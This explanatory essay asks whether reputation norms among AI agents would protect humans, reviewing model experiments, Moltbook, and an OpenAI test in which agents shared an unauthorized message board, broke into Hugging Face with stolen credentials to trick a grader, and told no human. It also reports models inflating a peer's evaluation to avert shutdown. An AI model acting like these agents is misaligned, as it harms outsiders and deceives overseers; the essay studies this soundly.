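Enslaved people had the same bodies as the people who bought and sold them, so a British reader could look at the plan of the slave ship *Brookes* and imagine lying there. Manoli and Pauketat review evidence that concern can spread from one kind of being to another. Many campaigners against slavery went on to campaign for animals, and children with a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. An AI agent has never been hungry or whipped, and it may have nothing like sympathy to extend. But it may have learned from human writing, including Douglass's, how people judge those who are cruel to the defenceless.

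Agents' norms could also change much faster than human norms have. Britain took 46 years to go from the London committee to the Abolition Act, while Louisiana removed 99 per cent of its Black voters from the rolls in eight years. A developer could change the norms of a million agents with one update, for better or worse. After a harmful update, humans might lose the protection they had relied on before they could organize a boycott.

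The third difference favours humans, who can shape how agents behave, whereas enslaved people had no say in how their owners were brought up. Douglass's mistress in Baltimore, Sophia Auld, had never owned anyone before and began by teaching him the alphabet. Her husband stopped the lessons, and Douglass watched the power she held over him turn her cruel. Humans write the texts that agents learn from, choose which behaviour to reward and can retrain agents that treat people badly. For now they also own the agents. Humans would be in the position of the excluded only if they lost much of that control, or if developers used it to train agents that served their owners at other people's expense.

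## How language models judge and treat humans in experiments

Whether agents penalize Elm for robbing Nadia will depend partly on how their underlying language models judge such an act. Researchers can present invented cases to the same models thousands of times, or give the models points to share and see who receives them. Most experiments so far used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have surpassed.

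### The norms models apply

Pires and colleagues, who simulated cooperation under different norms, also measured which norms 21 language models apply. They wrote 43,200 prompts in which one person (the donor) helps another (the recipient) or refuses to. The prompts varied what was at stake, such as money or food, and used men's and women's names from many cultures. Each prompt gave the model an existing opinion of the recipient, and the model had to judge the donor as good or bad.

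All the models except Llama 2 7B, an early, small model, judged that helping recipients with good reputations was good and refusing them was bad. Most also approved of helping recipients with bad reputations, but they disagreed about whether refusing them was good or bad. These judgments place most of the models somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions came closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B applied something like stern judging.

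The move towards simple standing is fairly good for outsiders, who fared much better under it than under stern judging in Nakamura and Masuda's model. It is worse for people with a bad record, though. If the agents' record wrongly shows that Priya doesn't pay for finished work, a language model that uses image scoring would still blame an agent for refusing her, while one that uses simple standing would excuse the refusal.

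Occasionally failing to condemn bad behavior can greatly reduce cooperation. The norm of OpenAI's GPT-4o looked close to simple standing, but the model sometimes gave a good reputation to a donor who had refused to help a good recipient. When Pires and colleagues simulated a population using GPT-4o's norm, cooperation was low. Agents could likewise condemn other agents for cheating humans in most cases and still fail to deter it.

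Nearly all the models also judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and apparent culture of the people involved, and the story's setting had a larger effect. If a first name can change a model's judgment, the label "human" or "AI" probably can too, but these results don't show in which direction.

An agent's instructions can also change its norm. When Pires and colleagues told some models that their ratings could influence others and that their goal was to maximize cooperation, all of those models moved towards image scoring. Asking the models to imagine themselves as the donor made some stricter and others more lenient.

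Wei and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge players in a three-player game. Each player decides whether to pay into a pot, which grows and is then split equally among all three. According to the researchers' mathematical model, cooperation is most stable when a good player contributes if both other players are good but not if exactly one is bad. The researchers called the two actions X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the judgments, and they gave the language models each case 50 times.

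Given only the basic facts, both models approved of paying in and disapproved of holding back in almost every case, as image scoring does. When the prompt also explained what successful norms have in common, or said that the norm had to resist free riders, the models approved of holding back more often, mainly when both of the other players were bad. When only one was bad, they approved of it in a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving".

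Such a rater would lower Elm's rating for robbing Nadia, but it would also lower Birch's for then refusing to work with Elm. As a result, Elm could have plenty of partners despite a bad reputation.

### Gossip against a cheat

A judgment can deter an agent only if other agents act on it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. The researchers had agents play the donation game and told them to pursue their own long-term gain. No two agents met twice, and only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. In one version, the recipient could then post a public message in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism.

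| Model | Donors who helped, without gossip | Donors who helped, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Each figure is an average of five runs. The runs with Gemini, Kimi and Qwen differed widely, so their figures are rough.

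Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always refused to help and never posted anything. The others helped it less and less as complaints about it accumulated. In a harder test, two defectors praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the defectors, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

The messages came from the recipients, so these agents were acting on complaints from victims, which is what Nadia needs. They also had a selfish reason to do so, because each would soon be a recipient, and shunning those who refused made the next donor more likely to help. A purely selfish agent lacks this reason to shun those who mistreat humans, because it will never be a human recipient.

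The models that reason before they answer followed these incentives most closely. Without gossip, none of them ever helped. Even with gossip, they mostly refused when the game had a known last round. A good reputation earns nothing in the last round, so there is no reason to protect it in the round before, and so on back to the first. Some of the chat models kept helping anyway. If better reasoning makes agents more responsive to incentives, it will help humans only where agents already lose something by cheating them.

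Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a 1 or a 0 and didn't say what the digits meant. Even after learning that 1 was good, several models cooperated less than they did with words. A registry such as ERC-8004, where the main entry is a number, may also lose some of the information that words carry.

### No direct test of human and AI victims

Each of these experiments has only one kind of recipient. In Pires and colleagues' stories, people help or refuse other people. Zhu and colleagues' agents deal with other agents, and Wei and colleagues' players are described only as players. The stories show that models take the treatment of humans into account when they judge a human donor. But a model could condemn a man who refuses to feed his neighbour and still excuse an agent that overcharges a human customer.

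A limited search found no experiment in which language models rate a donor whose victim is human in some cases and an AI in others. The closest was *Outraged AI* (2025), which makes language models bystanders who can pay to punish an unfair division of money, much like the bystanders in Papua New Guinea. It reports that emotion influenced the models' decisions more than the cost of punishing did, but it examines why models punish rather than whom they protect.

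*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which observers judge human and artificial donors by different norms. The norms differ because people seem to judge other people by their intentions and machines by their actions. Even a few interactions with an artificial agent helped the simulated humans tell defectors from cooperators, which raised cooperation. But the norm in this model depends on who acts, while Nadia's protection depends on how observers take the victim's identity into account.

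The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could write one report in which an agent keeps a client's money, change only whether the client is a person or an AI, and ask models to rate the agent and say whether they would hire it.

The second answer matters more. In the earlier hotel example, Elm does better by being honest only if a report raises the share of partners who refuse it by more than 67 percentage points. If a report raised refusals by 80 points for an AI victim and by 60 for a human one, the models would clearly disapprove of both thefts, but Elm would still gain by robbing the human.

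### Sharing points between insiders and outsiders

Nobody seems to have run this test, but researchers have tested whether agents favour their own group over humans when they hand out rewards. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated a classic social psychology experiment with 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini. They first split the agents into two groups with meaningless labels. Each agent then divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. The first column was best for one recipient, the thirteenth was best for the other, and the seventh treated them equally. The choosing agent gained nothing directly.

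When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, low columns favoured that insider. Wang and colleagues used three tables, which differed in how much the outsider lost when an agent favoured the insider. They then repeated the experiment with all 64 agents in one group and told them that everyone in the other group was human.

| What the outsider loses when the insider gains 1 point | Average column when the other group is AI agents | Average column when the other group is human |
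|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

In the bottom row, the agents' average choice against other agents was close to column 3, which gives the insider 11 points and takes 10 from the outsider. Against humans, it was almost exactly the equal column. The agents also chose columns close to the middle when both recipients belonged to the same group, so their favouritism depended on the recipients being from different groups.

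Wang and colleagues think models have learned from human writing to favour their own group, but also to follow a norm of treating people fairly, which limits this favouritism. The norm works only if the agent believes it is dealing with a person, so the favouritism could return when agents doubted that the humans were real.

Agents online would often doubt that they are dealing with a human. If agents treat humans more fairly than unknown agents, any program has a reason to claim to be human, which gives agents a reason to doubt the claim. Nadia could remove the doubt by proving that she is a person, but a dishonest agent could use the same proof to pick its victims.

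The set-up also leaves room for other explanations. Wang and colleagues gave each agent the profile of a pupil at a boarding school, so the agents may have been answering as pupils rather than as AIs. The agents were also told that their final result would depend on how others shared out their points, which is the situation in which Yamagishi expected people to favour insiders. The finding about humans is encouraging, but it comes from one small model sharing out points, not from agents judging a theft.

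### Whose word models take

Even agents that disapprove of robbing humans must believe Nadia's complaint before they penalize anyone for it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models give as much weight to humans as to other AIs. They used 12 openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and nine sets of questions that each had one correct answer.

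Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. In a new session, the model saw each of these questions again, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When these participants had no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3 per cent of cases. The researchers then divided the participants into groups and told the model which group it belonged to.

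| How the prompt divided the participants | Models followed a wrong majority from their own group | Models followed a wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The models followed a wrong majority more often when it consisted of AIs. There is no clear evidence that they discounted humans, since the difference between 11.8 and 13.3 per cent could easily be chance. But they did discount participants who merely had the other colour. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to take people seriously. Or the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, so labelling them human would change little.

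People show a much stronger bias of this kind. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues modelled theirs on, people gave the majority's wrong answer 32 per cent of the time when there were no group labels, 58 per cent when the majority came from their own group, and 8 per cent when it came from another.

A lone dissenter made the models more likely to follow a wrong majority. When six participants from the model's own group were wrong and one from the other group was right, the models followed the majority 21.4 per cent of the time, averaged over the three ways of dividing the participants. The effect was weakest when the dissenter was a human among AIs, but even then the models sided with the AIs more often than when no human spoke up. If six agents say that Elm is honest and Nadia truthfully says that it robbed her, her complaint could make a rater trust the six more.

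Reasoning removed most of these effects. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their thinking before answering, the models followed a wrong majority only 6.7 per cent of the time if the participants had no labels, and whether the participants were AIs or humans no longer made a significant difference. Agents that reason before they rate one another should therefore be fairer to Nadia. But reasoning takes more computing, and an owner may not want to pay for it when the agent is only rating someone else's conduct.

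These were exam questions that the models could answer unaided. A rater who wasn't there when Elm took Nadia's money has no independent knowledge of what happened, and may rely more on what others say.

How a complaint is written may matter as well as who files it. Walter Laurito and colleagues found in *AI-AI Bias* (2024) that language models favour text by language models over text by people. Nadia could then lose a dispute because she wrote her own complaint while a model wrote Elm's reply. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) broke those results down by which model wrote each text and which model chose it, and detected no extra preference among models for their own writing. The bias looks more like a shared taste in style than loyalty, and Nadia can get around it by asking a model to draft her complaint.

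Models show something closer to loyalty when a bad rating has drastic consequences. According to Dietrich (2026) in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models inflated another model's evaluation to save it from shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. An agent might report Elm more honestly if the penalty were a refund or lost business.

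### How models weigh human and AI interests

Other experiments test whose interests models value more. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred models' values from their choices between outcomes, then calculated how much of one good a model would trade for another. GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans, though not all. It also valued a life in Pakistan above one in China, and a life in China well above one in the United States.

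*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared how ten models ranked values in dilemmas that affected either humans or other AIs. On average, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when the dilemma affected humans, privacy 5.9 places higher and professionalism 4.7. The more capable models ranked values more similarly in the two cases. This could mean that they extended their concern for humans to AIs, or that they had less special concern for humans. The rankings can't distinguish between these explanations because they show only the order of a model's values, not how much it cares about anyone.

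In *ABHBench*, a newer benchmark by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), 12 models first answered three written dilemmas 118 times each. They then acted as androids in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*.

| Dilemma | How often the models put human interests first |
|---|---|
| Sacrifice an android to save a human | 94% to 100% |
| Sacrifice an android to keep information that could save a human | 61% to 100% |
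| Kill an android to obtain information needed for human safety | 0% to 100% |

In the third dilemma, 7 of the 12 models refused to kill the android more than half the time. GPT-4o mini always refused and GPT-4.1 mini never did. One version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 explained that shooting the android would treat androids as tools without value.

Li and colleagues consider this inconsistent with the models' readiness to sacrifice androids in the first two dilemmas. But many people who would save one stranger instead of another would refuse to shoot somebody for information. To show that a model protects androids as much as humans, the researchers would have needed a version in which the person to be shot was human. The first dilemma is clearer, and nearly every answer to it favoured the human.

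Models' answers to written dilemmas may not reliably predict how they act. Nine of the 12 models made significantly different choices when they saw a game scene with images and dialogue than when they read a short text version of the same dilemma.

Models may also treat humans worse when their own survival is at stake. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed 11 models in simulations where agents needed resources to survive. An agent could take from a shared supply, cooperate with the others, or break the rules by tapping a resource that humans depended on. The models behaved so differently from one another that Birch could learn something useful from the name of the model that runs Elm. Giving agents a simulated sense of guilt and satisfaction made them break the rule much less often and cooperate more.

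In the newest of these studies, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested how models treat each other. They put Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven work settings and recorded whether the models seemed to care about another AI's welfare. In one setting, a model managed a second AI whose work received insulting comments from an automated reviewer. The manager could comfort the second AI and also file a complaint about the reviewer.

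Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted the insulted AI in 43 per cent of trials, though Grok almost never did. No model filed a complaint in more than 10 per cent of its trials. The complaint rate matters more for a reputation system, because sympathy doesn't lower anyone's rating unless it leads to a report, and bystanders such as Omar depend on those reports.

Claude and Gemini showed more concern for models of their own family than for other models, while Grok showed less. Averaged over the settings, these gaps were as large as 13 percentage points. Claude also showed more concern when helping interfered less with its own task. If the same is true of its concern for humans, reputation will again protect people best where treating them decently interferes little with an agent's task. Cassel and colleagues included no human recipients, so we can't tell from their figures whether models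 care more about AIs than about people.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that describe how the two companies want their models to behave. Soffer and colleagues compared the documents' guidance on how models should treat users and other AI agents. Both documents cover users at length and other agents far less. Their guidance on other agents concerns whose instructions a model should follow. A model should treat the output of a tool or a subordinate agent as information, not as an order.

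Soffer and colleagues read the documents as leaving open how much weight a model should give another agent's answer when the two disagree. Birch would face a similar problem if Nadia said that Elm had robbed her and Cedar said that Elm was honest. A rule about authority wouldn't tell Birch whom to believe, because neither Nadia nor Cedar is giving Birch an order.

Rules about users also protect people unevenly. Nadia is Elm's user, so a model that follows such rules should not rob her, but she isn't the user of the other agents she complains to. Omar isn't a user of any agent in the story, and Soffer and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover people in his position. Loyalty to a user could even hurt both of them, since Birch's user may profit from dealing with Elm.

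Soffer and colleagues could not tell whether training causes the models to trust other AIs more or just fails to remove that tendency, because developers don't publish how they train models to weigh other agents. If either document included a sentence on how to judge an agent that mistreats a human, outsiders would at least have something to test.

### Would the concern for humans last?

An optimist could answer most of the worries in earlier sections by arguing that training has already taught models to value humans. The models in Pires and colleagues' study judged it wrong to refuse help to people with good reputations. Wang and colleagues' agents stopped favouring their own group when the others were human, and almost every model in Li and colleagues' first dilemma saved the human rather than the android. If agents inherit these attitudes, they may lower Elm's reputation for robbing Nadia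 even if humans have nothing to offer them and no way to retaliate.

This reply is reasonable for models as developers release them, but owners can give agents other goals. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to maximize their own gain, and six of the eight models never helped anybody unless gossip made helping worthwhile. Nothing suggests that agents given this instruction would make an exception for humans. Soffer and colleagues warn that training agents in teams and rewarding them for collaborating could strengthen their trust in other AIs.

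Competition could wear the concern away even if nobody wanted that. Suppose that nine in ten agents shun any cheat, while the rest shun only those that cheat agents. One potential partner in ten is like Elm, honest with agents and dishonest with humans. The stricter agents turn these partners down and, if they can't find others, earn 10 per cent less. If owners adjust every month how many agents of each type they run, in proportion to what each type earns, the ratio of strict agents to lenient ones starts at 9 to 1 and shrinks by a tenth each month. After 21 months it is

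9 × 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.98,

so the strict agents are in the minority.

Developers could prevent this because, unlike living things, each new AI model comes from a developer's training, not from whichever agents earned most. A developer can therefore restore a norm that owners' choices have weakened, which is the point of Boudry's comparison with domestication. This works as long as developers want to restore the norm and owners don't write instructions that override it.

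Customers could also reverse the trend. In the example, strict agents would not decline if people gave them a little over 11 per cent more business than lenient ones. Other agents could do the same by refusing to deal with anyone who works with Elm, but they would have to disapprove of agents that help a cheat. Most of the models Pires and colleagues tested approved of such help.

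## What communities of AI agents have praised and punished

In 2026, AI agents also interacted in large numbers outside such experiments, and researchers could read what they wrote to one another. Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in January. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared an unauthorized message board during a test, and many of them attacked another company. The messages from both platforms show what agents approved of and objected to.

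### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in themed communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down, and the votes add up to a public score called karma. People can read the site but are supposed to post only through an agent.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents got onto Moltbook. An agent's owner runs OpenClaw, a free program that keeps the agent working on the owner's computer, and installs Moltbook's instructions in it. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. It reads the latest posts and may comment on one or write its own.

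According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners could shape what their agents said by writing text files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some wrote much more detailed files than others. Some people bypassed the agents. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) recounts that the security company Wiz traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that the news site 404 Media found a flaw that let people post as any agent.

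Li tried to measure human influence on agents from the timing of their posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person prompting it to post will interrupt that pattern. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were regular enough to look autonomous, 54.8 per cent were irregular enough to suggest human prompting, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral episodes, including manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

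The percentages are rough because the checklist lets an agent skip posts, which can make its timing irregular even without human involvement. An agent that posts with perfect regularity may also be repeating opinions its owner wrote into its files. Votes and comments on Moltbook are therefore partly evidence of what owners wanted.

### Votes that carried little information

Agents on Moltbook almost never downvoted comments. Of the 6.7 million comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, 1,084 received a downvote, about one in 6,000. On human platforms, 10 to 20 per cent of votes are typically downvotes. Upvotes were also scarce on Moltbook, where 97.3 per cent of comments had none.

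The agents may have had opinions that they never turned into votes. Moltbook's instructions advised them to upvote good posts, but they mostly ignored this until Moltbook made voting an explicit step in the checklist. If agents elsewhere behave the same way, people who run a registry and want agents to report the mistreatment of humans should put reporting on the agents' task list, because a general statement that humans matter might change very little.

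Agents also rarely interacted with each other more than once. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 3.3 per cent of ties were mutual, meaning each agent had commented on the other's posts, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Other researchers found 2.9 and 4.1 per cent. Agents that seldom meet again can't rely on direct reciprocity, so they would need a good public record of one another's conduct, which karma didn't provide.

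Some of the scores were probably fake. In *Risk Assessment Report*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) recorded 65,306 upvotes for a manifesto calling for a "total purge" of humanity, and warned that somebody might have manipulated the votes. The same post had a score of 190 in a later dataset, which runs to 5 February.

### What agents objected to

When agents did object, they did so verbally. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) used 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments to study how agents responded to risky instructions. They counted posts containing words such as "run", "must" or "how to" as instructions (18.4 per cent of posts), and comments containing words such as "unsafe" or "risky" as warnings. Warnings made up a larger share of comments on instructions than of comments on other posts, and insults were rare on both.

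This test is loose, since it would count "You must read this poem" as an instruction. Manik and Wang also could not tell whether any agent followed the instructions. The warnings mainly protected agents that might have followed them, and those agents' owners. An agent that warns others about a dangerous program is protecting its own community, and might say nothing about a program that harms only strangers.

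The clearest case of norm enforcement concerned spam. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents for a month. Many posted short blocks of code to create units of a digital token, and these posts made up 96 per cent of all posts on 9 February. In communities unrelated to tokens, the paper found 886 posts discussing the spam, 305 of them complaints.

Complaints came from 21 of the 30 communities that received and discussed the spam, and from 30 of the 60 that discussed it without receiving any. So agents, or their owners, will criticize conduct that hasn't directly affected them, which is what Nadia would need from the agents that read about Elm. But the spam was spoiling a site that all the agents used, whereas Elm's theft didn't harm other agents.

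The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an agent called Eudaemon that campaigned against other agents' automatic upvoting, although the posts in question seemed to have only one or two upvotes each. The blog's author suspected that Eudaemon's owner was behind some of the agent's posts.

### Posts for and against humans

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used keywords to class 13,644 posts from Moltbook's first nine days as pro-human and 646 as anti-human, a ratio of 21 to 1. They judged that the anti-human posts were often satire.

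This is encouraging but is weak evidence about reputation. An agent can praise humans without giving anything up, and many owners would have wanted their agents to sound friendly. The count also doesn't measure how agents judged one another's treatment of a particular person.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to that when they examined how agents responded to attacks. They looked for seven kinds of attack, including anti-human rhetoric and attempts to make other agents run commands or abandon their safety rules.

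| Response to attack posts | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Discussed the post as philosophy | 17.0% |
| Warned others or reported the post | 7.5% |
| Went along with it | 4.9% |
| Neutral | About 71% |

More agents warned about the attack than complied with it, but more than twice as many treated it as an interesting idea. Some of the philosophical replies may have been polite disagreement, which these categories would not capture.

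Attack posts also had higher scores, averaging 309 against 51 for other posts. But the four highest-scoring posts on the site were all attacks, with about 2.8 million points between them. Zhang and colleagues found fewer than 16,000 attacks in all, so those four must have supplied more than half of their points. Without them, the attack posts' average would be below 140. Given the doubts about Moltbook's votes, these scores are poor evidence that agents approved of the attacks.

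In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) examined almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts and found that negative ones drew many more replies, most of them neutral in tone. A large number of replies therefore doesn't show that agents approved of a post. Feng and colleagues found that agents tended to withdraw from hostile exchanges. Withdrawing keeps arguments short, but an agent that withdraws without lowering the offender's rating does nothing to deter the next offence.

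The agents behind the worst posts may not have chosen their views. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave as they did. Shunning by other agents would have deterred only owners who cared about their agents' standing.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, with nobody steering their conversations, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how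 to control them, read the agents' messages and private reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to complete by the permitted method. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the automatic grader worked, so that they could trick it into passing them anyway.

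Agents called one another "peers" and the whole group "the collective". They gave away discoveries that no longer helped their own tasks, and passed on their notes when their time was running out. An agent could claim a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to an absent colleague. It announced a countdown, gave others time to veto, and then went ahead. The owner thanked it on returning. Agents that ignored requests to hold off caused anger. One agent found that its work had changed despite its request, and suspected a reckless or malicious peer.

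The group also expected its members to make sacrifices. Some experiments were almost certain to make an agent fail its own task, and coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers. One agent promised to run such an experiment but tried to delay it by two hours. A second agent told the first that it had already lost its chance of a good score, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. The first agent decided to go ahead, but the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

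These agents rebuked one another for breaking promises and disrupting shared work, but an agent could earn praise for harming outsiders. When one agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face, another called it "BRILLIANT", repeated it and posted the method for everyone.

### Who objected on behalf of humans

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. Many acknowledged in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One reasoned "We should continue" because it had concluded that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack.

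A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and decided not to take part, but it did so in its private reasoning, where other agents could not approve or object. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

One agent did object openly to the treatment of a human. A colleague had gained access to somebody else's email account and asked the board to approve or veto using it to ask a researcher for a private data set. The agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact and social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and its colleague obeyed.

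The agent that vetoed the email has the same name as the one that first got private data out of Hugging Face. If they were the same agent, it objected to deceiving one identifiable researcher but not to breaking into a company. That would be bad for people like Omar, whom an agent can harm without contacting them. Still, a single objection stopped the email, because the agents already had a custom of respecting vetoes.

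No agent told a human what was happening. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. The agents instead took their complaints to the group that was carrying out the attack. One agent noticed an exposed private key and called for urgent containment on the message board.

These findings rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to search and summarize the records because many ran to millions of tokens. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have made them look better coordinated and less deceptive than they were.

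### Tribe or trained habit

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents behaved like a tribe. Members of a swarm, such as ants, respond to what their neighbours are doing. Human tribes also copy their peers' customs, admire members who make sacrifices, and build institutions that preserve what earlier members learned. Morris sees these tribal behaviours in the agents' holds and vetoes, their risky experiments, and the digital signatures that some agents adopted to prevent impersonation.

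If Morris is right, agents can quickly develop the norms and sanctions that in-group policing requires. They could use the same sanctions against a member that refused to harm outsiders. The pressure on the reluctant volunteer shows what an agent with doubts might face, although the volunteer's doubts were about its own score.

The agents' stated reasons make loyalty look less important. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

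| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To restart the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour | 21 |

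Nearly all the volunteers expected to gain something useful for their own task. They also often had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents with little time left, and many volunteers believed the grader would fail them anyway. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments cancelled its own attempt when it decided the risk to its score was too great.

Morris also compares the agents' attempts to alter their records to people managing their reputations. METR found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader and rarely thought about human readers.

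OpenAI had taught its models to work together using an official tool, and it believes the agents cooperated because that habit carried over, even though they had separate tasks and no such tool. It calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers that drew agents away from their goals. OpenAI has an interest in calling the incident rare, and its own report describes agents using improvised message boards during training as early as May.

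OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the test. In later preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product, Codex, cut the models' tendency to break into forbidden systems to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. How agents treat outsiders can therefore depend heavily on a few pages of instructions, at least when no peers are urging them on.

### Many copies and few consequences

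About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model. If one copy finds a reason to join, the others probably will too, so the 700 participants' decisions are closer to one decision repeated than to 700 independent ones. A market whose agents come from several developers might contain more objectors.

The agents also had little reason to worry about their reputations. They had names but no lasting scores, and most would stop running within days. Nobody at Hugging Face could post a complaint on the board, and the agents had been asked to break into software as part of the test. On Moltbook the accounts lasted longer, but an agent lost little if others thought badly of it. Much of what agents wrote there may also have imitated the human forums in their training data, where complaints about spam are common.

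The AI Village, a long-running public experiment, avoids some of these problems. It runs 27 models in a shared group chat, keeps their safeguards on and gives them an address for contacting the people in charge. The agents sometimes correct one another when one considers gaming a score. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 pressured Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was recovering from a bad spell, to accept an invented performance measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent from a different developer, refused to go along with it and so sided with the target, but that target was an AI rather than a human.
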